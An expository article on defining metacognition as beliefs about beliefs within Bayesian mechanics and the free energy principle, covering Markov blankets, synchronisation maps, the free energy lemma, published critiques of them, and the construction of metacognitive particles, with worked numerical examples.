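# Metacognition as Beliefs about Beliefs in Bayesian Mechanics

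## What is metacognition, and why describe it in the language of physics?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People use it when they judge that they have studied enough for an exam, or feel sure that a forgotten name will come back to them. According to Proust's encyclopedia article *Metacognition* (2025), the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s. Much of the research since then has been about memory. Psychologists ask people to predict or rate their own recall, then compare those judgments with how well they actually recall.

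Lancelot Da Costa (Imperial College London and the VERSES AI Research Lab) and Lars Sandved-Smith (Monash University) propose calling a physical system metacognitive when some of its internal states encode a probability distribution over other internal states, which in turn encode beliefs about the world outside. The definition doesn't mention people or memory. It belongs to Bayesian mechanics, the mathematics that relates the motion of a system's internal states to the beliefs one can read off them.

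### Monitoring and control

Suppose a traveller remembers that a train leaves at 10:20 but starts to doubt the memory on the way out of the door. The traveller tries to picture the ticket, fails, and phones the friend who made the booking. Remembering the time is ordinary cognition about a train. The doubt is metacognition because it is about the memory, and it changes what the traveller does next.

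Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave psychology its standard analysis of such cases. They split cognition into an object level, which here does the remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information upwards, which updates the model. Control is the flow downwards, which starts, continues or stops some process at the object level. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone, like speaking without listening, gives the meta-level no information about the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level, so the relation is asymmetric. Two systems that model each other would not qualify, nor would a system that monitors another but cannot control it.

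Monitoring can be inaccurate and still steer behaviour. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students studied each item on a list for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure of getting everything right. They stopped when they felt they had learned the material, but then recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection roughly as an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument that produces valid output but also has distortions to measure.

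*Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) describes quiz contestants who press the buzzer before they have recalled the answer, because they feel that they know it. Psychologists now think that such feelings rest on cues, such as how familiar the words of the question are. In the 1990s they largely gave up the earlier idea that an inner mechanism detects the state of the memory and produces the feeling. If the feelings do rest on cues, people learn about their own minds somewhat as they learn about the outside world, by inference from imperfect evidence. Probability is the mathematics of inference, so it is a natural way to describe monitoring.

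### What counts as a belief

*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) uses "belief" to mean a probability distribution over some quantity, specified by a few parameters. Such a belief need not be conscious, and its owner may be unable to put it into words.

Their own example is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which has two parameters: a mean $m$ and a precision $\Pi$. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a sharp belief has a high precision. Let $x$ be the departure time in minutes after ten o'clock. The traveller's memory puts it at 20, give or take a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The variance is then 100 and the precision 0.01. The friend on the phone says 10:40, and the friend's reports have a standard deviation of 5 minutes around the truth, which makes their variance 25 and their precision 0.04. Bayes' rule gives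 the belief that the traveller ought to hold after hearing the report $y$:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

For Gaussians the rule reduces to simple arithmetic. The precisions add up, and the new mean is the average of the two times, weighted by precision:

$$\Pi_{\text{new}} = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.01 \times 20 + 0.04 \times 40}{0.05} = 36$$

The traveller should now expect the train at 10:36, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. The friend's word gets four times as much weight as the memory.

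The calculation so far involves a first-order belief, a belief about something outside the traveller, and treats the precision of the memory as a fixed number. In a second-order, or metacognitive, belief, the unknown is a parameter such as that precision. Say the traveller cannot tell how sharp the memory is, and gives equal probability to a precision of 0.01 (vague) and 0.04 (sharp). Provided the memory is as accurate as its precision implies, a report of 10:40 is about seven times as likely if the memory is vague as if it is sharp. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the memory is vague rises from 0.50 to 0.87. The new estimate of the departure time also changes. It would be 10:36 with a vague memory and 10:30 with a sharp one, so the average weighted by these probabilities is a little after 10:35.

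One can also have a distribution over the mean. It would express uncertainty about which time the memory holds, which is perhaps closer to having a word on the tip of the tongue.

Under the proposal, arithmetic of this kind counts as introspection only if the parameter is one that the system's own internal states encode. The arithmetic alone is not enough, since statisticians routinely put distributions over unknown variances and nobody supposes that their models are thinking about themselves.

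### Divergence, information and noise

Three more pieces of mathematics recur in this literature. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \int q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average difference in surprisal between the two distributions, where the surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The divergence is about 1.7 nats (natural units) from the traveller's new belief to the old one and about 7.6 nats in the opposite direction. Because the order matters, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

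Mutual information measures how much two quantities reveal about each other. It is the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\,\big]$$

Before the phone call, taking the memory's precision as 0.01, the mutual information between the departure time and the friend's report is about 0.8 nats. This is the average amount by which a report would shift the traveller's belief, across all possible reports. The actual report was unexpected and shifted the belief by about twice as much. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa later use mutual information to measure the strength of a system's sense of its own agency.

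The last piece is the one that brings in physics. A stochastic differential equation, also known as a Langevin equation, describes how something moves when part of its motion is regular and part is random:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t)) + w(t)$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state $x$, $f$ is the flow, or regular part of that change, and $w$ is noise. For example, if $x$ is the temperature of a cup of coffee in a room at 20 degrees, the flow might be $-0.1\,(x-20)$ degrees per minute. At 80 degrees, the flow cools the coffee at 6 degrees per minute, while small draughts change the temperature randomly. Because of the noise, the equation determines a probability distribution over whole trajectories, which this literature calls paths, rather than a single trajectory.

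For a system with many parts, each part has its own line in the equation, and the variables in that line's flow are the ones that act directly on that part. We can therefore specify that the outside world affects a brain, for example, only through the senses. The theory uses such restrictions to express the idea of a boundary, or Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent.

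### How the proposal came about

The starting point was *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), published in *Physics of Life Reviews* in 2023. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, originated the free energy principle, the claim that things which persist behind a boundary behave as if they infer what lies outside it. The paper calls these things particles, whatever their size, and sorts them into kinds. Strange particles have negligible internal noise, and their actions reach their internal states only through their senses, so they have to infer their own actions as well as what lies outside the boundary.

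Friston and colleagues illustrate the predicament with a fish. An observer sees it hunting for food, but the fish, as they describe it, believes only that the water carries it along benevolently, delivering food to its mouth. It does not know that it is acting. They suggest, without developing the idea, that a creature able to recognise its own agency might need a deeper model of the world, one with "beliefs about beliefs in the form of beliefs about uncertainty or precision".

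Da Costa, who co-wrote the paper, took it up with Sandved-Smith in a short commentary for the same journal, written in November 2023. *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024) distinguishes particles that only hold beliefs about the world from particles that also hold beliefs about some of their own beliefs, and gives the equations of motion for one example of the second kind. Their full paper, from May 2024, added particles nested inside other particles, an account of mental action (a higher level changing the parameters of a lower-level belief) and an argument about the sense of agency.

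The stated aim is a physics of cognition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa reason that physicists can formulate much of their subject with stochastic differential equations, so a theory of cognition compatible with the rest of physics should start there too. This is fair, but compatibility is a weak constraint, because the same form of equation also describes coffee cups and share prices. The theory becomes one of cognition only by interpreting certain internal states as beliefs. Friston and colleagues point out that internal states are hidden behind the boundary, so we can say only that it "looks as if" those states are inferring what is outside.

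A physical description of metacognition doesn't rely on verbal reports, so in principle it applies to a monkey or a machine on the same terms as to a student. It also suggests a test that a purely psychological definition does not. Researchers could record how a system behaves over time, estimate its equations of motion, and check whether they have the required structure.

Nobody has yet carried out that test for this definition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe their paper as theoretical, and it contains no experiment or simulation of its own. They leave it to future work to specify the exact conditions under which a system has the beliefs they describe, and say that those conditions will make numerical simulation possible.

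### What to ask of the definition

We judge a definition by its usefulness, since no experiment can refute it. A useful definition of metacognition has to pick out the real cases, including those in animals and young children. Proust reviews evidence that monkeys, dolphins and rodents monitor their own perception and memory, and that 20-month-old children turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Psychologists still argue over such findings, because some count uncertainty as metacognitive only if the creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. Bayesian beliefs need not be explicit, so the physical definition should more easily include monkeys and toddlers. The definition must also allow second-order beliefs to be wrong, as they were for the students who recalled 49%.

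The definition should also exclude trivial cases. Proust reports a worry that if unconscious prediction and correction are enough for metacognition, keeping one's balance might qualify, which many people would find absurd. The usual reply is that metacognition assesses the quality of information and involves conscious feeling. A definition based on flows and distributions cannot use this reply unless someone finds physical counterparts for the reply's terms. The brain estimates the body's tilt and has to determine how much to rely on the inner ear relative to the eyes. If that involves one set of states tracking the precision that another set encodes, balance may count as metacognition under the definition. Because the theory's particles range from molecules to people, admitting too much is a greater danger than admitting too little.

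Finally, the definition should predict something psychologists would not have expected from talk of monitoring and control alone. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa offer some candidates. They expect the brain to contain groups of neurons whose activity drives neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how other neurons respond. Neuroscientists have known of such groups for decades, so this prediction is a weak test of the definition. They also predict that their measure of the sense of agency will correlate with how people behave in a task where each participant must work out which of several moving squares they control. This is a stronger test because the correlation might not exist.

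## When does a physical state count as a belief about something outside it?

A second-order belief has to be about a first-order one, so the proposal needs an account of which physical states are beliefs. In Bayesian mechanics, an internal state counts as a belief if a fixed rule maps it to a probability distribution over external states, and if the most likely internal state yields the distribution that Bayes' rule would give someone who knew the state of the boundary. This definition doesn't require understanding or intention. Critics have disputed several steps in the mathematics it depends on.

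### Four sets of variables

Friston and colleagues begin by sorting variables into four sets. For a single cell, the external states $\eta$ describe the surrounding fluid, the sensory states $s$ the membrane, the active states $a$ the filaments that move the cell, and the internal states $\mu$ the chemistry inside. Sensory and active states together make up the blanket, $b = (s, a)$. Each set has its own line in the Langevin equation:

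$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + w_\eta \\
\dot s &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + w_s \\
\dot a &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + w_a \\
\dot\mu &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + w_\mu
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines do not contain $\mu$, so the cell's chemistry cannot act directly on the fluid or the membrane. The last two do not contain $\eta$, so the fluid cannot act directly on the filaments or the chemistry. This pattern of missing variables is called sparse coupling.

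Sparse coupling is a statement about causes, whereas a Markov blanket is a statement about statistics:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

The cell's chemistry may well correlate with the temperature of the fluid. But the equation requires that someone who already knows the state of the membrane and the filaments would learn nothing more about the temperature by examining the chemistry. Sparse coupling doesn't guarantee this, even though it means that the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. Much of the dispute about the free energy principle starts from this point.

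Outside influences can also cross real boundaries without passing through the senses. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the examples of X-rays and gravity, which act on neurons directly.

### A belief in three variables

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, get round the difficulty by assuming the blanket outright. They consider systems in a steady state, where the probability of each configuration no longer changes over time, and they take that steady-state distribution to be Gaussian with a mean of zero. The equations of motion behind it can be nonlinear and very complicated. With several variables, precision becomes a matrix $\Pi$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a Markov blanket is simply a zero in that matrix, at the entries that link external to internal states. Their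 example has one external, one blanket and one internal variable, in that order:

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The density of a Gaussian with mean zero is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 x^\top \Pi x)$. Multiplied out, this is

$$p(\eta, b, \mu) \propto \exp\!\big[-(\eta^2 + b^2 + \mu^2 + \eta b + b\mu)\big]$$

Because the corners of the matrix are zero, the exponent has no term in $\eta\mu$. If we fix $b$, the density splits into one factor that contains only $\eta$ and another that contains only $\mu$, which is the blanket condition.

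To give the letters some content, let $\eta$ be the temperature of the fluid, $b$ the stiffness of the membrane and $\mu$ the concentration of some protein inside the cell, each measured as a deviation from its usual value in arbitrary units. (Membranes do stiffen in the cold. The protein is invented.) Inverting the matrix gives the covariances:

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -0.5 & 0.25 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.25 & -0.5 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

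Temperature and protein have a correlation of 0.25/0.75, or one third, so someone who measured only the protein would have some idea of the temperature. Given the stiffness, the correlation is zero.

To find out what the stiffness reveals about the temperature, collect the terms in $\eta$ and complete the square: $\eta^2 + \eta b = (\eta + b/2)^2 - b^2/4$. As a function of $\eta$, this is the exponent of a Gaussian with mean $-b/2$ and variance $1/2$. The terms in $\mu$ have the same form, so

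$$p(\eta \mid b) = \mathcal N(-b/2,\ 1/2), \qquad p(\mu \mid b) = \mathcal N(-b/2,\ 1/2)$$

If the membrane is 2 units stiffer than usual, one should expect both the temperature and the protein to be 1 unit below normal.

The synchronisation map $\sigma$ takes the expected internal state to the expected external state for the same blanket state. Here both are $-b/2$, so $\sigma(\mu) = \mu$. Da Costa and colleagues then assign to every internal state a Gaussian centred on $\sigma(\mu)$, with the variance that the external state has when the blanket is fixed:

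$$q_\mu(\eta) = \mathcal N\big(\eta;\ \sigma(\mu),\ \Pi_\eta^{-1}\big) = \mathcal N(\eta;\ \mu,\ 1/2)$$

The internal state encodes this belief. A protein level of $-1$ encodes the belief that the temperature is $-1$, give or take 0.71. When the protein is at exactly the level expected from the membrane, the belief equals the correct posterior.

As the protein level changes, the mean of this belief about temperature changes, but its variance stays the same. This holds for every system that the result covers, because in a Gaussian distribution the precision of some variables given the rest is constant. Such a system therefore cannot become less certain, as the traveller does on starting to doubt a remembered departure time. A higher-level state could still track the belief's mean, but it would have no changes in precision to track. Precision can vary only if the steady state is not Gaussian,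 and Da Costa and colleagues treat such steady states only approximately, by fitting a Gaussian around one of the peaks.

The match with Bayes' rule holds for the expected protein level. The actual level fluctuates around it with a variance of 1/2, so the belief the cell encodes at any moment is on average 0.5 nats from the correct posterior. If the protein always stayed at its usual level, the encoded belief would be only 0.25 nats away. In this example, the internal noise therefore adds more error than the link to the membrane removes.

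### When the map exists

Lemma 2.1 of Da Costa and colleagues gives the exact condition for a synchronisation map. Write $\bar\mu(b)$ and $\bar\eta(b)$ for the expected internal and external states given $b$. These three statements are equivalent:

1. There is a function $\sigma$ such that $\sigma(\bar\mu(b)) = \bar\eta(b)$ for every blanket state $b$.
2. Any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state.
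3. $\ker \Pi_{\mu b} \subset \ker \Pi_{\eta b}$.

The kernel of $\Pi_{\mu b}$ is the set of changes to the blanket that leave the expected internal state unchanged. Such changes are allowed as long as they carry no information about the outside.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because a function cannot give two outputs for one input. For statement 3, the expected states are linear in $b$, so two blanket states share an expected internal state exactly when their difference has no effect on it. Statement 2 then requires that this difference also has no effect on the expected external state. This gives the kernel condition for the covariance matrix, and multiplying by invertible matrices turns it into the condition on $\Pi$.

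In the example, the map exists because the entry linking protein to membrane is 1. If that entry were 0, the expected protein level would be 0 whatever the membrane did. The expected temperature would still vary, so no function could determine it from the expected protein level. The map can also fail when the inside has too little capacity. For example, one protein cannot encode both the temperature and the acidity of the fluid if each affects the membrane in its own way.

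Failures of this kind are rare when there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. If we then draw the coefficients in $\Pi_{\mu b}$ at random, the map exists with probability 1. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that in linear systems the map does not even require a Markov blanket. A system therefore needs little to have a first-order belief in this sense. The mercury in a thermometer plausibly has one, with the glass as its blanket.

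### What the right belief minimises

Variational free energy measures how well an internal state is doing, given the state of the blanket:

$$F(b, \mu) = D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big] - \ln p(b, \mu)$$

The divergence measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct posterior. The other term is the surprisal of the particle's own state. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than this surprisal.

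The free energy lemma says that the most likely internal state is also the one with the lowest free energy. Let $\bar\mu$ be the most likely internal state for a given $b$ (for a Gaussian, this is also the expected one), and let $\mu$ be any other. Then

$$F(b, \mu) \ \ge\ -\ln p(b, \mu) \ \ge\ -\ln p(b, \bar\mu) \ =\ F(b, \bar\mu)$$

The first inequality holds because the divergence cannot be negative, and the second because $\bar\mu$ is the most likely internal state. The final equality holds because $\bar\mu$ encodes the correct posterior, which makes its divergence zero. In the cell, $F = 2(\mu + b/2)^2 + b^2/2$ plus a constant, and its minimum is at $\mu = -b/2$, as expected.

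Free energy can also be written as complexity minus accuracy:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb E_{q_\mu}\big[\ln p(b, \mu \mid \eta)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, which here is the ordinary distribution of temperatures. Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the particle's own states. When the membrane is 2 units stiffer than usual, the best protein level is $-1$. Complexity is then 0.7 nats and accuracy is $-2.8$, so free energy is 3.5 nats. If the protein stayed at 0, complexity would be almost nil, but the belief would explain the stiff membrane so badly that accuracy would fall to $-5.5$ and free energy would rise to 5.5 nats.

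The proof uses only the fact that the best internal state encodes the right posterior. It doesn't constrain what the other internal states encode. The lemma only locates a minimum and doesn't specify how a system reaches it, even though "minimise" suggests a process.

Da Costa and colleagues simulated the process separately, starting systems from an improbable blanket state and letting them relax. In one simulation, with two variables of each kind, free energy averaged over many runs fell steadily. They warn that even the average can rise for a while if the system has a strong solenoidal flow, which carries it around the contours of its probability distribution instead of towards the peak.

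### Does a boundary guarantee a blanket?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither sparse coupling nor conditional independence implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables don't directly influence each other, but they still have a correlation of 0.15 given the sensory and active variables.

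This is because a membrane's past cannot be inferred from its present state. The membrane may have affected both the fluid and the chemistry a moment ago, and those effects remain in both. The fluid and the chemistry therefore correlate in a way that the membrane's current state cannot explain.

For the opposite failure, Da Costa and colleagues supply an example of their own. They keep the precision matrix of the cell and add a circulation between the external and internal variables:

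$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= -\eta - 1.5\,b - 2\mu + w_\eta \\
\dot b &= -0.5\,\eta - b - 0.5\,\mu + w_b \\
\dot\mu &= 2\eta + 0.5\,b - \mu + w_\mu
\end{aligned}$$

The $-2\mu$ in the first line and the $2\eta$ in the last now make temperature and protein act on each other directly across the membrane. The steady-state distribution is still the same, and so are the blanket, the map and the belief, so a Markov blanket in this sense need not be a causal boundary.

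Biehl and colleagues also found a more serious fault in Friston's original argument, from 2013. Friston assumed that the actual internal state, at each moment, encodes a belief that satisfies the free energy lemma. They proved by counterexample that there may be no such belief, and that where there is one, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. Friston had argued that because the divergence between the belief and the posterior has zero gradient, it must be at its minimum and therefore zero. But a quantity whose gradient is zero everywhere is constant, and the constant can be any size.

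Later versions, including that of Da Costa and colleagues, use the most likely internal state instead of the actual one, and Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to these versions. But they point out that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it is unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside rather than the boundary. The three-variable cell supports this point, since its membrane carries 0.20 nats of information about the temperature and its protein only 0.06.

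Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, a condition early formulations had not made explicit. They also wrote that the counterexamples do not violate the lemma's assumptions. To get from sparse coupling to a blanket, they also exclude circulation between the active and internal states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. Narrowing the lemma in this way saves it but leaves open how many systems it still covers.

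### How rare are the required systems?

Aguilera and colleagues took up that question for the simplest systems that could qualify, linear ones with weak coupling. They expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strengths. With one variable in each set, the entry that must vanish is approximately

$$\Pi_{\eta\mu} \approx -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\big(C_{\eta s} C_{\mu s} + C_{\eta a} C_{\mu a}\big)$$

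where $\varsigma^2$ is the strength of the noise and $C_{\eta s}$ is the strength with which the sensory state acts on the external one, and likewise for the others. The blanket fails whenever a blanket variable acts on both sides at once, unless the two products happen to cancel.

How much this matters depends on the size of the couplings. If each is 0.1, the leftover correlation between inside and outside is about 0.005, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. The bigger problem is that the derivations Aguilera and colleagues examined also have a stricter requirement, that all circulation between the four sets of variables vanish. At the same couplings, that circulation is about ten times larger than the leftover correlation. Making the couplings symmetric removes some of it, but removing the rest requires cutting the direct links from active to external states and from sensory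 to internal states, which are roughly what anyone would mean by acting and sensing. Biehl and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in a different way. Da Costa and colleagues assume the blanket and allow any circulation, so their theorem still holds, but it can't be claimed to hold for every system with a boundary.

The remaining objection is that some derivations treated the average rate of change of the external state, given the blanket, as if it were the rate at which the best estimate changes. In the cell without circulation, the average rate of change of the temperature, taken over all the moments at which the membrane has a given stiffness, is exactly zero. Yet the best estimate of the temperature, $-b/2$, changes whenever the stiffness does. Aguilera and colleagues simulated a system with six variables and found that a quantity driven by the average flow drifted away in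 a random walk, while the true best estimate did not. They conclude that we can learn little from free energy gradients about how a particular system behaves. They compare this to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which would not help us much to predict what any one animal does next.

One line of reply is that small systems are unrepresentative. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out the condition under which a sparsely coupled linear system has a blanket, given the restriction on circulation that Friston, Da Costa and Parr had introduced:

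$$\Pi_{\eta\mu} = 0 \iff Q_{\eta s}\,\Pi_{s\mu} = 0$$

Here $Q_{\eta s}$ describes the circulation between external and sensory variables. An entry of the product can be nonzero only if at least one sensory variable both circulates with the given external variable and has a direct statistical link to the given internal variable. If interactions are local, only a small fraction of the sensory variables in a large system meet each condition, and the chance that any meet both shrinks as the system grows.

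This is a good reason to expect any one entry to vanish. But an exact blanket requires all of these entries to vanish together, and their number also grows with the system, so the argument supports an approximate blanket better than an exact one. The argument also depends on locality, and Heins and Da Costa leave to future work whether realistic models are local enough. It is not obvious that the brain is, since it has many long-range connections.

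### From states to paths

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) agrees that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct on the points he discusses, and that a theory about states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a theory about paths would do better. He also co-authored the paper in which Friston and colleagues set out such a theory.

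Friston and colleagues represent a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment. A Taylor series reconstructs the rest of the path from these values. They do not assume a steady state. The probability of a path depends on how much noise it would take to produce it, and the most likely path, called the path of least action, is the one the flow produces when the noise is zero.

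This change makes internal and external paths conditionally independent given the whole history of the blanket, provided that the noises are independent and the starting states are independent given the blanket. The probability of a complete history is a product of factors, one for each line of the equations of motion. Under sparse coupling, no line contains both $\eta$ and $\mu$, so the factors for the outside separate from those for the inside once the blanket's history is fixed. The membrane's past influence no longer undermines the independence, because conditioning on the whole history fixes the membrane's past too.

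The synchronisation map is now the weak point. Friston and colleagues need it to take each blanket path to a most likely internal path, and to be injective, meaning that no two blanket paths lead to the same internal path. The internal path can then stand in for the blanket path, and they can define the belief it encodes as the posterior over external paths. They conjecture injectivity but do not prove it. In a footnote, they reason that continuous paths form an infinite-dimensional space, and that maps between such spaces are typically injective.

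Even if the conjecture typically holds, it can fail in a particular system. It holds if a single internal variable obeys $\dot\mu = b - \mu$, because the blanket path can be recovered from the internal one as $b = \dot\mu + \mu$. If the variable instead obeys $\dot\mu = b_1 + b_2 - \mu$, the conjecture fails, because only the sum of the two blanket variables can be recovered. Failure may be more likely in biological systems. Da Costa and colleagues mention that the visual pathways compress the signal from the retina, so that many different retinal images lead to the same signal in the cortex.

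By analogy with Lemma 2.1, a weaker condition would be enough, namely that blanket paths sharing an internal path imply the same distribution over external paths. Friston and colleagues offer a conjecture instead of proving such a lemma for paths. They also include the map in their formal definition, which counts something as a particle only if its most likely internal paths encode a distribution over external paths. By that definition, all particles have beliefs, and the open question becomes which things are particles.

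With the map in place, the free energy lemma for paths follows by the same argument as for states. The gaps in the two versions are in different places:

| | States, Gaussian steady state (Da Costa and colleagues) | Paths (Friston and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of inside and outside | Assumed | Follows from sparse coupling and independent noise |
| Synchronisation map | Proved to exist exactly when Lemma 2.1 is satisfied | Conjectured |
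| Free energy lemma | Proved for the expected internal state | Proved for the most likely internal path, if the map exists |
| Precision of the belief | Constant | Can vary |

The worry about averages remains for noisy systems, because a result about the most likely path describes an actual trajectory only if noise is negligible. Otherwise, Friston and colleagues acknowledge, it describes something like an average over many repetitions, such as neuroscientists' average of the brain's responses to a repeated stimulus.

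### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues sort particles by how they act and how noisy they are. An inert particle has no active states, and its internal states cannot affect its sensory ones, so nothing that happens inside it can be observed from outside. No observer could therefore find out whether it minimises free energy. Their example is the interior of a black hole. An active particle has some active states.

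A conservative particle is an active particle whose internal and blanket states all follow paths of least action, because the noise acting on them is negligible. Friston and colleagues suggest that this could hold for all large objects, in which random fluctuations average out. Without noise, the sensory path determines what the active and internal states do, so both minimise free energy. Action doesn't affect the complexity of a belief, so it can lower free energy only by improving accuracy, which it does by making the sensory states fit the prediction. For example, a thermostat does this when it turns on the heating.

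A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states have no direct effect on its internal states. The internal path then depends on the sensory path alone, and the belief it encodes covers the particle's own actions as well as the outside world:

$$q_\mu(\eta, a) = p(\eta, a \mid s)$$

Here $\eta$, $a$, $s$ and $\mu$ stand for whole paths. The construction needs its own injective map from sensory paths to internal paths, and Friston and colleagues also conjecture that this map exists. The fish that does not know it is swimming is a particle of this kind.

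These gaps don't affect models in which the designer supplies the beliefs. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2026) separates active inference from the free energy principle. Kenny gives the agent a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of a world that moves between unobserved states in discrete steps, and derives both perception and action by minimising a single Kullback-Leibler divergence. No blanket or synchronisation map is needed, because the agent's beliefs are explicit in the model. Biehl and colleagues likewise exempt work that starts by assuming an agent that minimises free energy.

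Sandved-Smith and Da Costa cannot use this exemption, because they want to read beliefs off the dynamics of a physical system. The map therefore has to exist in the system itself. Da Costa and colleagues describe how one might check this by recording an organism's neural activity, its surroundings, and its receptors and muscles over time, testing whether the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary, and then applying Lemma 2.1.

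## What makes a system metacognitive on this definition?

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define a particle as anything that keeps a Markov blanket for some period of time. A cognitive particle is a particle whose internal paths encode beliefs about external paths. A metacognitive particle is a cognitive particle in which some internal paths $\mu_2$ encode a posterior belief about other internal paths $\mu_1$, which carry at least part of the belief about external paths.

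Friston and colleagues counted something as a particle only if it had beliefs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa deliberately drop that condition and require only a boundary. Whether a rock or a cell has beliefs, and whether it has beliefs about those beliefs, then depends on its dynamics.

Strictly speaking, $\mu_2$ encodes a distribution over parameters, but they also defend the phrase "beliefs about beliefs" on the grounds that the parameters describe a distribution completely. If $\mu_1 = 3$ encodes the belief that the temperature is 3 degrees, give or take 1, then a probability of 0.7 that $\mu_1 = 3$ is a probability of 0.7 that the system holds exactly that belief.

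The paper constructs such a particle in two ways. In the first, the higher paths depend on the lower ones only through the senses they share. In the second, the higher paths have their own boundary inside the system, with their own senses and actions.

### Passive metacognition

The construction that uses the shared senses comes from Da Costa and Sandved-Smith's earlier commentary (which numbers the levels the other way round). It starts from a strange particle, the noiseless kind to which the fish that does not know it is swimming belongs. The interior then divides in two:

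$$\dot\mu_1 = f_1(s, \mu_1, \mu_2), \qquad \dot\mu_2 = f_2(s, \mu_2)$$

Since $\mu_1$ does not appear in the equation for $\mu_2$, the lower paths can affect the higher ones only indirectly. They influence the particle's actions, the actions change the world, the world changes the senses, and the senses drive $\mu_2$. Both papers give the example of a person who suddenly cannot taste coffee, is surprised, and turns to introspection.

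The higher paths have no noise and respond to nothing but the senses. Anyone who knew the whole sensory path would therefore learn nothing more about the world, the actions or the lower paths by looking at $\mu_2$. The sensory path is a Markov blanket between $\mu_2$ and everything else, which allows the same step as for the fish. The most likely higher path, given the senses, encodes

$$Q_{\mu_2}(\eta, a, \mu_1) = P(\eta, a, \mu_1 \mid s)$$

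The only change from the fish is the extra item $\mu_1$. The higher part of a metacognitive fish's brain would encode a belief about the water, the movements of its fins and the activity in the rest of its brain, all on the evidence of one stream of sensation. Averaging over the water and the fins leaves the belief about the lower paths alone:

$$Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1) = \iint Q_{\mu_2}(\eta, a, \mu_1)\, d\eta\, da$$

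This is a belief about some internal paths, but not obviously a belief about a belief. The definition of a cognitive particle assigns a belief about the world to the whole interior, $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$. Suppose the particle's estimate of the temperature were $\mu_1 + \mu_2$. Then $\mu_1$ alone would not determine an estimate, and a distribution over $\mu_1$ would be about only part of a belief.

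Sandved-Smith and Da Costa deal with this by assuming a mean-field factorisation, a standard approximation that treats a joint distribution as a product of independent ones:

$$Q_\mu(\eta) = Q_{\mu_1}(\eta)\, Q_{\mu_2}(\eta)$$

The factors of a mean-field approximation usually concern different variables. For instance, $\mu_1$ might encode a belief about the temperature of the surrounding fluid and $\mu_2$ a belief about its acidity. A distribution over $\mu_1$ is then a distribution over possible beliefs about temperature. In the formula, however, both factors range over the whole of $\eta$, so it would also fit two beliefs about the same quantity that the particle combines, like the traveller's memory and the friend's report, whose precisions add. On either reading, $\mu_1$ alone determines one factor, which is all the argument requires. The factorisation itself may not be necessary, since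 the commentary presents it only as perhaps the easiest way to see the point.

The example doesn't quite fit the definition of passive metacognition, though. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define it as the case where higher paths can influence lower-level beliefs only through the shared blanket, but $\mu_2$ appears in the equation for $\mu_1$, so here the higher paths act on the lower ones directly. Deleting $\mu_2$ from that equation makes the particle passive in the stated sense, and the derivation still holds because it relies only on the equation for $\mu_2$.

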